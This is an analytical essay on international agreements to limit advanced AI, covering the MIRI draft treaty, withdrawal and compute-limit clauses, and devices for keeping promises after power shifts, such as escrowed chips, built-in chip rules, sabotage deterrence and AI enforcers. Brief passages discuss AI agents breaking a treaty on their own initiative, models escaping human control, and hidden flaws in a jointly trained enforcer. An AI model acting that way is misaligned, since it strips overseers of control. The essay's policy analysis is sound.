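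The signers promised to develop common ways of evaluating advanced models, publish non-sensitive results and share information about serious incidents. The developers also promised mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The declaration has no compute limit or deadlines. It also has no clauses on revision or withdrawal, but a political declaration hardly needs them, because a signer can stop following it.

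Separately, the United States and China agreed at a summit in Washington in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House used President Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

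Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. That leaves little time to settle questions that the Security Council has not settled in eighty years, such as which countries deserve a veto.

### A treaty built around two countries

The fullest draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they think it could kill everyone.

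The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. The upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared and monitored site within 120 days. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms could produce more capable AI without exceeding the limit on computing power.

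An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want control to reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities", and they expect a small council to react faster than a large one. The two members would decide by consensus, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. They could also amend the treaty for all parties. The other parties could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but would have no vote.

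These rules would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory, since a short-notice inspection of a suspected site also needs consensus. In 1931, Japan used a similar right to vote down the League Council's deadline for leaving Manchuria. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the monitoring data and relying on their intelligence services to find what inspectors miss.

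### If the geopolitical realities change

Suppose India became a leading AI power. The Council could admit it only if the United States and China both agreed, and either might suspect that India would side with the other. A seat would probably be as hard to get as a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Ordinary parties would also have little bargaining power, because a country outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips, though one that could make its own advanced chips would be harder to ignore.

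If one of the two founding members fell far behind, it would keep its seat and its veto, as Russia did at the UN after 1991, which would give it a good reason to stay. The stronger member could not loosen the limits or gain more control without the other's consent, so it might prefer to leave.

Power could shift in this way without anyone breaching the agreement. Countries could still run existing models on monitored chips, and the United States has far more chips to run them on. China might gain instead by adopting AI faster in its factories. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead in AI technology. The United States would therefore give up more at the start, and a later American government might want to reverse that.

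A party could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it would have to send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or disable them under supervision. If it later seemed to be developing superintelligence, other countries could respond with measures ranging from sanctions to military strikes on its AI hardware. A small state might accept these conditions, but if the United States gave notice, the Council members in charge of removing its chips would be China and the United States itself.

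### Finke's conditions for relaxing a limit

Most proposals to limit AI assume that the limits will end one day, but they say little about how. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, imagines that China and NATO members have signed an agreement to limit compute and will raise the limit in steps. He assumes that they cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

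He surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them defined a success that would end the agreement. Instead, they mostly set rules for parties that want to leave early.

Two of his cases involve the same power shift, the collapse of the Soviet Union. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences indefinitely, but the United States left it in 2002. President George W. Bush cited possible attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states, and how the world had changed since the Soviet collapse. START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the two countries signed in 1991, survived the end of the Soviet Union a few months later. The United States probably kept START because it still wanted limits on Russian warheads, but it no longer wanted limits on its own defences.

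Finke judges possible conditions for raising a compute limit by four criteria, which he ranks in this order: accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A condition is accurate if the parties can meet it only by dealing with the risks of AI. It should also leave them enough sovereignty that they would rather stay in the agreement than cheat, let them verify that they have met it, and have a successful precedent. The ranking depends partly on the balance of power. Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, and thinks that a larger lead would allow more emphasis on accuracy. The table gives his ratings.

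| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the limit has no end) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
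| Conditions agreed later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the most accurate condition, but nobody has defined how much progress would be enough. The parties could leave that judgement to a council of experts, though governments might weigh the risks differently and resent losing control. If the condition were instead a joint global project that had to include a particular country, that country could keep the limit in place for everyone by staying out.

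Finke therefore recommends setting the limit now and agreeing on the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Until then, a party could leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

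His model is the Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer, whose parties first committed to research and accepted binding limits later. AI develops much faster than ozone loss, so he would impose the limit from the first day.

Even with a limit on computing power, AI would keep improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held for five years, a training run at the limit would produce a model that would have needed 243 (3⁵) times as much computing power at the start. The country with the best algorithms would benefit most, so the balance between the parties could change considerably before they discussed the new conditions.

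### The four-month notice period

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a race with a country outside the agreement. This country was far behind, but it has obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty limit and is starting to build a data centre. The signatories may lose their lead if they are still bound by the limit when the data centre is ready. Finke assumes the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The fastest plan for a data centre of that size, about a gigawatt, allows 12 months, but builders have completed one frontier facility in about four, so the notice period should be no longer than four months.

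If construction took only two months, signatories that gave notice on the day building began would still be bound by the limit for two months after their rival could start training. They would also need time to detect the construction and decide to leave, so a four-month notice period may already be too long. The time the rival needs for its training run gives the signatories some margin. Reliable monitoring of chips worldwide would provide more warning and allow a longer notice period.

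The calculation also depends on the limit being high. Scher and colleagues set an upper limit of 10²⁴ operations. By their figures, 16 H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so 1,600 could reach the limit in the same time. At 700 watts each, those chips would draw little more than a megawatt, about a thousandth of what a gigawatt data centre draws. A country could probably install them in an existing building within weeks. With a limit this low, even a two-month notice period might be too long.

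Scher and colleagues chose 12 months' notice because they wanted time to make sure that the departing country could not build dangerous AI. Shorter notice would better protect the parties from outsiders. A treaty could address both risks by requiring a year's notice in general but only a few weeks' if the parties jointly confirmed that an outsider was catching up.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if there were no capable outsider, citing the relative success of the Washington naval treaty. But that treaty let any party end it after a fixed term, and Japan did so at the first opportunity. It is therefore better evidence for barring withdrawal for a fixed period than for barring it permanently.

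### Article 62 and an expected power shift

A dissatisfied state would have few legal ways out of a treaty without a withdrawal clause. Under Articles 54 and 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it could leave if every other party agreed. It could also try to show that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. Otherwise, it might invoke a fundamental change of circumstances.

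Suppose the United States and China signed the Scher draft without its withdrawal clause, and five years later AI had made one of them far stronger. The conditions of Article 62, which also largely reflect customary law, would apply as follows:

1. The change must concern circumstances that existed at signing. This would be easy to show, because the parties would have declared their large chip clusters to each other.
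2. The change must be fundamental. A few more months' lead in AI models would not be enough, but the ability to disable the other country's defences probably would.
3. The parties must not have foreseen the change. This is the greatest difficulty, since governments already treat AI as a contest for power. Scher and colleagues chose three-yearly reviews because the field is prone to rapid shifts. A state could argue that nobody had expected the shift to be so large or to favour that particular country, but this is a weak argument when everyone knew that a large shift was possible.
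4. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of both sides' consent. In the draft's preamble, the parties act out of fear of human extinction, which does not depend on which of them is stronger. A preamble that tied the limits to a stated ratio of computing power would make the claim easier.
5. The change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations requires the same of a strong country as of a weak one. The duty to disclose training code and data is a better basis for the claim, because disclosure could become much more dangerous if the other side learned to exploit it.

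If a state claimed it could leave an AI agreement because the balance of power had changed, the claim would probably fail, mainly because the parties had expected AI to change that balance. A state that had grown stronger through secret training could not make the claim at all, since it would be relying on its own breach of the agreement.

The procedure is also slow, since a disputed claim can take more than a year even to reach conciliation. METR's latest estimate is that the length of the tasks AI models can complete grows about tenfold a year. A withdrawal clause is faster, and a well-drafted one lets a state leave without proving anything to a court.

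### When a country outside the agreement catches up

Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply if a non-signatory gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. A claim on that ground is stronger than one based on a power shift between the parties. Both parties could plausibly say that they had accepted a limit only because nobody else was close to overtaking them. The change would also threaten both, so neither would be using its own new strength to escape a promise.

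The requirement that the change was unforeseen remains a problem. Scher and colleagues warn that if the United States and China stopped without making other countries stop too, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft contains rules for dealing with non-parties, and Finke bases his notice period on the same danger. Any treaty that followed either proposal would therefore contain evidence that its parties had foreseen the change.

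The parties' obligations would also stay the same, although meeting them would become more dangerous. Ukraine made a comparable argument about Russia's use of landmines, and the other parties to the mine ban rejected it. A court might be more receptive if the treaty named the absence of outside competitors as a basis for the limit. But negotiators who foresaw that a competitor might appear could write down what should happen then.

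### Fixed shares, reviews, formulas and expiry dates

Permanent terms, such as two council seats or the same compute limit for everyone, are the simplest to check and leave little to argue about. They suit the parties as long as their relative power doesn't change much. Once it does, a dissatisfied party has to break the treaty or leave it.

Scheduled reviews give such a party another choice. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it, but they have adapted it through conferences every five years. But a review can produce only what the parties will accept, and the IMF's last two quota reviews left its members' shares unchanged. Reviews also give the stronger party a date to present its demands. Under the Scher draft, it could give notice of withdrawal shortly before a conference and offer to cancel the notice in return for better terms.

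A formula could adjust the compute limit without a new negotiation each time. For example, the limit could fall by a factor of three every year to offset better algorithms. Starting from 10²⁴ operations, it would reach 10²² in just over four years, and the treaty would then forbid every run that had needed approval at the start. The parties would have to trust the estimate of algorithmic progress behind the formula. Scher and colleagues instead propose that people decide when to change the limit. The head of the technical staff could change it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

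Using a formula to distribute votes would be riskier. If votes depended on each country's share of the world's AI computing power, governments could gain influence by building more data centres, which would encourage the race the agreement was meant to slow. National income would be harder to inflate, but it might not reflect a shift in military power.

An expiry date lets governments sign without committing themselves forever. Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to end will spend its last years preparing to scale up, and that companies will concentrate their lobbying on the renewal. His plan would also postpone the hardest bargain until the parties knew who was ahead. Because the limit would end unless they agreed to extend it, the party with the better outside option could refuse and wait. The Scher draft instead continues the limit until both council members agree to change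 it. This favours whichever member prefers the existing terms, at least until the other gives notice.

More flexible terms may still be necessary to get an agreement at all. A government that expects to stay ahead is unlikely to accept limits it can never change or withdraw from. But if one party later becomes much stronger than the others, it can use the same flexibility to demand concessions in return for staying.

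The best compromise is probably to update the compute limit every year and make council seats and voting rights much harder to change. Whichever country is ahead, a compute limit becomes outdated within a year or two because algorithms improve. If the parties had to renegotiate seats and votes every time they updated the limit, a dispute could leave them with a limit that no longer restrained anyone.

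## Ways to keep promises credible after AI has changed the balance

A treaty can let its parties revise the terms or leave, but neither right protects a weaker party if the stronger one no longer has a reason to keep its word. As Powell's condition describes, a rising state may be unable to credibly promise a declining one enough to keep it from acting first. Researchers have proposed ways to address this problem for AI, ranging from public pledges to rules built into chips and armed AI systems that would enforce a treaty. The main test of each is whether it would still bind a party that had become much stronger than the others.

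### Penalties that shrink as power grows

Patell and Guest imagine that the United States is on course for a decisive strategic advantage, if such a thing is possible, and wants to persuade its rivals not to attack first. They propose a strategy they call restraint, in which the United States would commit itself not to threaten other countries' survival even if its AI systems made this easy. They argue that restraint would serve American interests, since a preventive war would do the United States great harm even if it won.

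Two obstacles make it hard to keep promises credible after AI has changed the balance of power. The power-shift problem is that a penalty that binds a state today may be trivial once that state is far stronger. A trillion-dollar fine would deter almost any government now, but perhaps not one whose economy AI had made twenty times larger. The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions may change along with its power. New officials take over, and the old ones may want more once they can get it, so even a sincere promise is weak evidence of how the country will behave later.

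A state can tie its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its promise. For example, a president could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could pass a law requiring its approval for any first strike. In Patell and Guest's model, this works only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance. If an aggressive government values dominance at 100 and the penalty is 20, it still gains 80 by breaking the promise. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival, and a state that no longer needs other countries has little reason to fear their disapproval.

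Sunk costs are even less useful. A state pays them in advance, whatever it does later, to show that it is serious, for example by mobilising troops in a crisis. To signal restraint, the United States might pay for research on making AI systems respect other countries' sovereignty. But after spending the 20, an aggressive government would still gain 100 more from dominance than from restraint. It would also gain more than a peaceful government from avoiding a preventive war, because it would then have the chance to dominate. It would therefore pay any amount that a peaceful government would, and its rivals would learn nothing from the payment.

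Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, where a third party holds property as security. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its promise. This penalty does not depend on reputation, but it has to outweigh the gains from dominance. A state that could overpower its rivals might also seize the chips, so the custodian would have to destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack.

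A penalty could also be automatic. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a "snapback" rule, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025. But Iran was much weaker than the countries enforcing the deal, so the precedent is weak evidence of whether such a penalty would work against the world's strongest state.

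The most ambitious option is a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the ability to break the promise. A missile could disable itself over a rival's territory, or AI systems could reliably refuse to help design weapons for a first strike. If this worked, the promise would hold even if temptations grew or intentions changed. But rivals would have to confirm that the known systems had these limits and that no secret ones lacked them. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals. A model that refused to design weapons could also still help with general research that led to them, or help build a successor without these limits.

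Patell and Guest think that promises of restraint will be hard to make believable without technical breakthroughs if rivals are convinced that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. They are more hopeful if rivals are unsure of this or expect to catch up eventually, because several imperfect measures together might then be enough to prevent a war. That seems right, but it means that such promises are most believable before AI has changed the balance very much. As the American advantage became more obvious, rivals would lose the doubts that had made modest assurances enough.

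### Rules built into chips

Building a foreclosure guarantee into the chips that run AI systems could make it checkable. Part III of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees describes a second processor, sealed in with each AI chip, that would check what the chip computes.

States could use these devices in two ways. Under a verification agreement, the devices would only produce proof of what the chips had done, and a state that stopped providing proof would expect the others to stop complying too. Under an agreement based on rules, the devices would block forbidden computations, such as training runs above a limit, and would accept new rules only if all the approving states had signed them cryptographically. A state could leave only by manufacturing chips without the device, which takes time and gives others warning, or by finding a way to break it.

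The built-in rules bind a stronger party better than a verification agreement would, but their failure would be worse. If one state discovered a flaw that unlocked all its chips at once, it could advance quickly while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a verification agreement would probably be more stable, since the other side could respond in kind as soon as it detected cheating. The full chip technology may also need several more years of development.

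They then calculate whether two rival blocs would keep such an agreement. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, and the value of losing a race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If one side breaks the agreement, both start racing, and the side that moved first can expect:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning

A state has no reason to break an AI agreement while the product of three terms is below 1: the value of winning a race relative to cooperating, the chance that the race avoids catastrophe, and the state's chance of winning if it moves first. Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperation and that a race carries at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The first two terms then come to at most 1.35 (1.5 × 0.9), so a state would break the agreement only if moving first gave it a better than 74 per cent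 chance of winning (1/1.35). Quick detection would keep that chance near 50 per cent, which makes the agreement look fairly safe.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise, and note that a state which valued resources in proportion to their amount might put it between 2 and 10. At 2, the chance of winning above which racing is worthwhile falls from 74 to 56 per cent, though a one-in-three chance of catastrophe would raise it to 75. Above a certain probability of catastrophe, racing is not worthwhile even for a state that is sure to win if catastrophe is avoided. They give this threshold as 1 divided by the value of winning, or 67 per cent in their main example, but their inequality gives 1 minus that fraction, or 33 per cent. They also concede that defeat by a rival is probably better than a catastrophe, which makes racing somewhat more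 tempting than the model implies.

A larger difficulty is the assumption that cooperation preserves the existing balance of power, and is therefore always worth 1 to both sides. This assumption is doubtful if AI keeps changing the balance while the agreement is in force. Aarne and Petrie allow for one side being ahead at the start, and suggest that the other could offer it concessions. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, breaking the agreement is worth 1.08 to it, so slightly better terms would be enough. If AI raised that chance to 95 per cent, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.28, and the other side would have to concede more.

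Unless the agreement produced large new benefits, the extra value for the leader would have to come from its partner. Suppose this left the agreement worth only 0.7 to the partner. The partner would then gain from breaking it if its chance of winning a race was above 52 per cent (0.7/1.35). Its odds would be that good only before the leader pulled far ahead, so it would have reason to break the agreement early. The model supports keeping an agreement while the balance of power holds, but we cannot use it to establish how long that will be.

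### Threats of sabotage

An agreement could try to preserve the balance of power. Aarne and Petrie distinguish this from a sovereignty guarantee, which lets one state pull ahead as long as it doesn't threaten the others' security. A leading state would much prefer to offer the guarantee, but a lagging state has reason to press for a lasting balance while it still has military and economic leverage, because it may be too weak to demand anything once new and unforeseen weapons appear.

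The crudest way to preserve a balance is to threaten to sabotage any project that would upset it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threat is to stop a dangerous project before it succeeds, unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Barnett and Scher describe how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip factories.

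In reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that promises of restraint could not be enough. Russia, they write, would not be comforted by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They argue that states can already disrupt one another's projects, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. They would direct the threat of disruption mainly at fully automated AI research, which they consider the most likely route to a sudden lead.

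The main advantage of sabotage over restraint is that it does not depend on a rising state keeping its word. But the weaker state has to notice the dangerous project in time, be able to damage it, and be willing to risk the response. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that the weaker state would notice in time. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are harder to see. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A government could also mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance and attack it.

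Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Three RAND researchers also object that a state is about as badly off if its project is sabotaged as if it abandons the project voluntarily, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to divert resources from research to protecting its data centres. This is a fair answer, though a threat that only slows a rising power may not reassure the state that is falling behind.

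The threat may also weaken with time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that enforcing limits by force assumes others can detect and interrupt progress before anyone builds smarter-than-human systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects deterrence to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. If a dangerous project needs fewer chips, there are fewer targets to sabotage. Barnett and Scher note that governments can improve both surveillance and sabotage, but a state that already had a large lead in AI could probably improve its defences faster. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves want the threat to hold only for some years, until states can replace it with a verification system.

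### Vetoes, joint projects and shared benefits

Aarne and Petrie describe less violent ways to preserve a balance. States could limit the total computing power in their data centres, share access to the best models, or do all frontier development in one international project. They could also give each bloc a veto over the others' AI chips, for example by making the chips stop working without a regularly renewed licence. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use the veto often, but think it would mainly help a lagging state insist that the leader slow down or share its technology.

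To get a working veto, the weaker party has to have its licensing system installed before the leader owns enough chips without it to get around the veto. In a joint project, the weaker party would have to contribute money or scientists and stop competing independently. In return it would get the same technology as its rival, but the stronger partner could later leave with everything its scientists had learned and more chips to use it on. Under limits on computing power, the weaker party would have to accept inspections and report honestly, and the leader could still gain through better algorithms.

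Under benefit sharing, the leader stays ahead but commits to giving others part of its gains. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that such deals are most attractive before anyone knows who will win. In its example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and have an even chance of dominating the world. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would keep 1. Forethought assumes that each doubling of resources is worth the same to a government, so this gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1). Each side would therefore much prefer a guaranteed 5,000.

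Once one side has won, however, it can keep all 10,000. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on AI and international law, acknowledges that states could easily break promises to share benefits as the gap between them widened. *Law-Following AI 3* describes a related bargain in which some countries give up militarily useful AI in return for security assurances from those that develop it. This would reduce the number of dangerous projects, but the countries that gave theirs up would lose one of their few means of enforcing the assurances.

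Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step, with each punishing small violations by the other. This can work only if no single violation is decisive and neither side can build up crucial technology in secret. The powers could also divide only the resources they expect to use within about twenty years and negotiate again later. There is a precedent in the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which provided for a review after thirty years so that its members could wait until they knew what the continent was worth. But a later negotiation, like any scheduled review, would favour whichever power was stronger by then, and both might race to be that power.

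### AI systems that obey a treaty

AI might also provide better ways to keep promises. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states design their AI agents to follow orders unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. The agents would interpret the treaty themselves and refuse forbidden actions, such as an attack on another country's critical infrastructure. States would need fewer intrusive inspections because the limits would be built into the agents.

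According to the article, ordinary AI agents could make treaties less reliable. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press. An AI agent that was loyal to its government but indifferent to law would do neither, and it might break a treaty on its own initiative if it judged that useful. Even an honest government would struggle to prove that it had not ordered the violation. Treaty-following agents could help with this problem whether or not the balance of power had changed.

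The article also suggests that such agents could make commitments to share benefits nearly irrevocable. This is less plausible if a government can retrain or replace its own agents. If an army and most ministries depended on millions of them, replacing them would at least be slow and perhaps visible to inspectors, which could give the other parties time to respond. It would not help a party that had become too weak to respond, or whose inspectors could no longer understand the systems they were checking.

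### An enforcer that rivals build together

The essay *Freeing Thucydides* goes much further and looks for an authority that could enforce bargains between great powers, which they now lack. The American states created such an authority over themselves when they formed a federal government, but rival powers have never had an institution that they could all trust with enough force to restrain them.

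The essay argues that trusted AI systems could fill this gap if rivals gave them control of weapons and a fixed set of rules to enforce. Rivals could train the systems together, inspect their weights or keep the weights in joint custody. AI systems might also negotiate the bargain and explain to leaders why it was better than fighting. Forethought similarly proposes a jointly built military under AI control. Historically, any force strong enough to restrain great powers would have been worth capturing. Forethought thinks this might be less of a problem with an AI system whose motives both sides had designed and could check.

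The essay acknowledges that verification may never end. Reading a model's weights does not reveal how it will behave, one side could sabotage a model during joint training, and any tool for checking the model also needs checking. The essay argues that rivals need only enough confidence to prefer the deal to the alternative. That is reasonable for rivals of similar ability, but if one is well ahead in AI, it is also better at hiding a flaw, and the weaker side would have to trust a system it could not fully examine.

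Timing is another problem. According to the essay, faster change normally makes commitment problems worse, but higher stakes should increase the pressure to negotiate. A reader objects that uncertainty about who will win could instead become intolerable and lead to war. The outcome depends on whether AI improves states' ability to make agreements before it gives one of them a chance to dominate. There is some reason to fear that the chance to dominate will come first, because a government can use a powerful AI system for its own purposes well before its rivals trust that system with their weapons. The essay also includes the possibility that one country might outgrow the rest while they are still working out how to make a deal.

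A successful deal could also be dangerous. Its terms would reflect who held military power at the time, and the AI enforcer could keep those terms in force permanently. If the AI systems served political leaders rather than their countries, the leaders of a few great powers could divide the world among themselves and exclude everyone else. Carr worried that orders which nobody can revise peacefully will eventually end in war. An unbeatable enforcer would prevent the war but could make an unjust settlement impossible to change.

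### Which devices would still bind a much stronger party

The table compares the main proposals, assuming that each was in place before one party became much stronger than the others.

| Device | What the weaker party needs | Would it still bind the stronger party? |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Voters or allies whom the stronger party still wants to please | Barely |
| Sunk costs | Nothing | No |
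| Chips held abroad | A custodian able to destroy them quickly | Only if losing them outweighs the gain |
| Built-in chip rules | A share in approving the rules | Until it breaks or replaces the chips |
| Threat of sabotage | Good intelligence and the means to attack | Only while the weaker party keeps both |
| Joint project | Skills or resources that the project cannot replace | Until it can manage alone |
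| Benefit sharing | A separate means of enforcement | Not by itself |
| Treaty-following agents | Continuing inspection of the models | Until it retrains or replaces them |
| Joint AI enforcer | Control of the design equal to its rival's | Probably, if the enforcer is strong enough and works as intended |

Only the joint enforcer could plausibly hold a much stronger party to its promises indefinitely, and it is also the furthest from anything that exists. Built-in chip rules and treaty-following agents would mainly delay the point at which the stronger party could break its promises. Even a delay of a year or two might help the weaker party a good deal if it could use the time to catch up or to bargain for something more lasting. The delay would help much less if AI progress was accelerating, because the leader's advantage could grow faster in that time than its rival's ability to respond.

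A confident leader has the least reason to accept the devices that bind most. Forethought's example gives a rough idea of how long a bargain might remain possible. In it, a power would prefer an even split to gambling on dominance until its chance of dominating passed about 92 per cent. That figure assumes that governments are very cautious about losing what they have. A government that valued every unit of resources equally would refuse an even split once its chance passed 50 per cent. Given the size of the American lead in computing power, some officials in Washington may believe that the United States has already passed that point.
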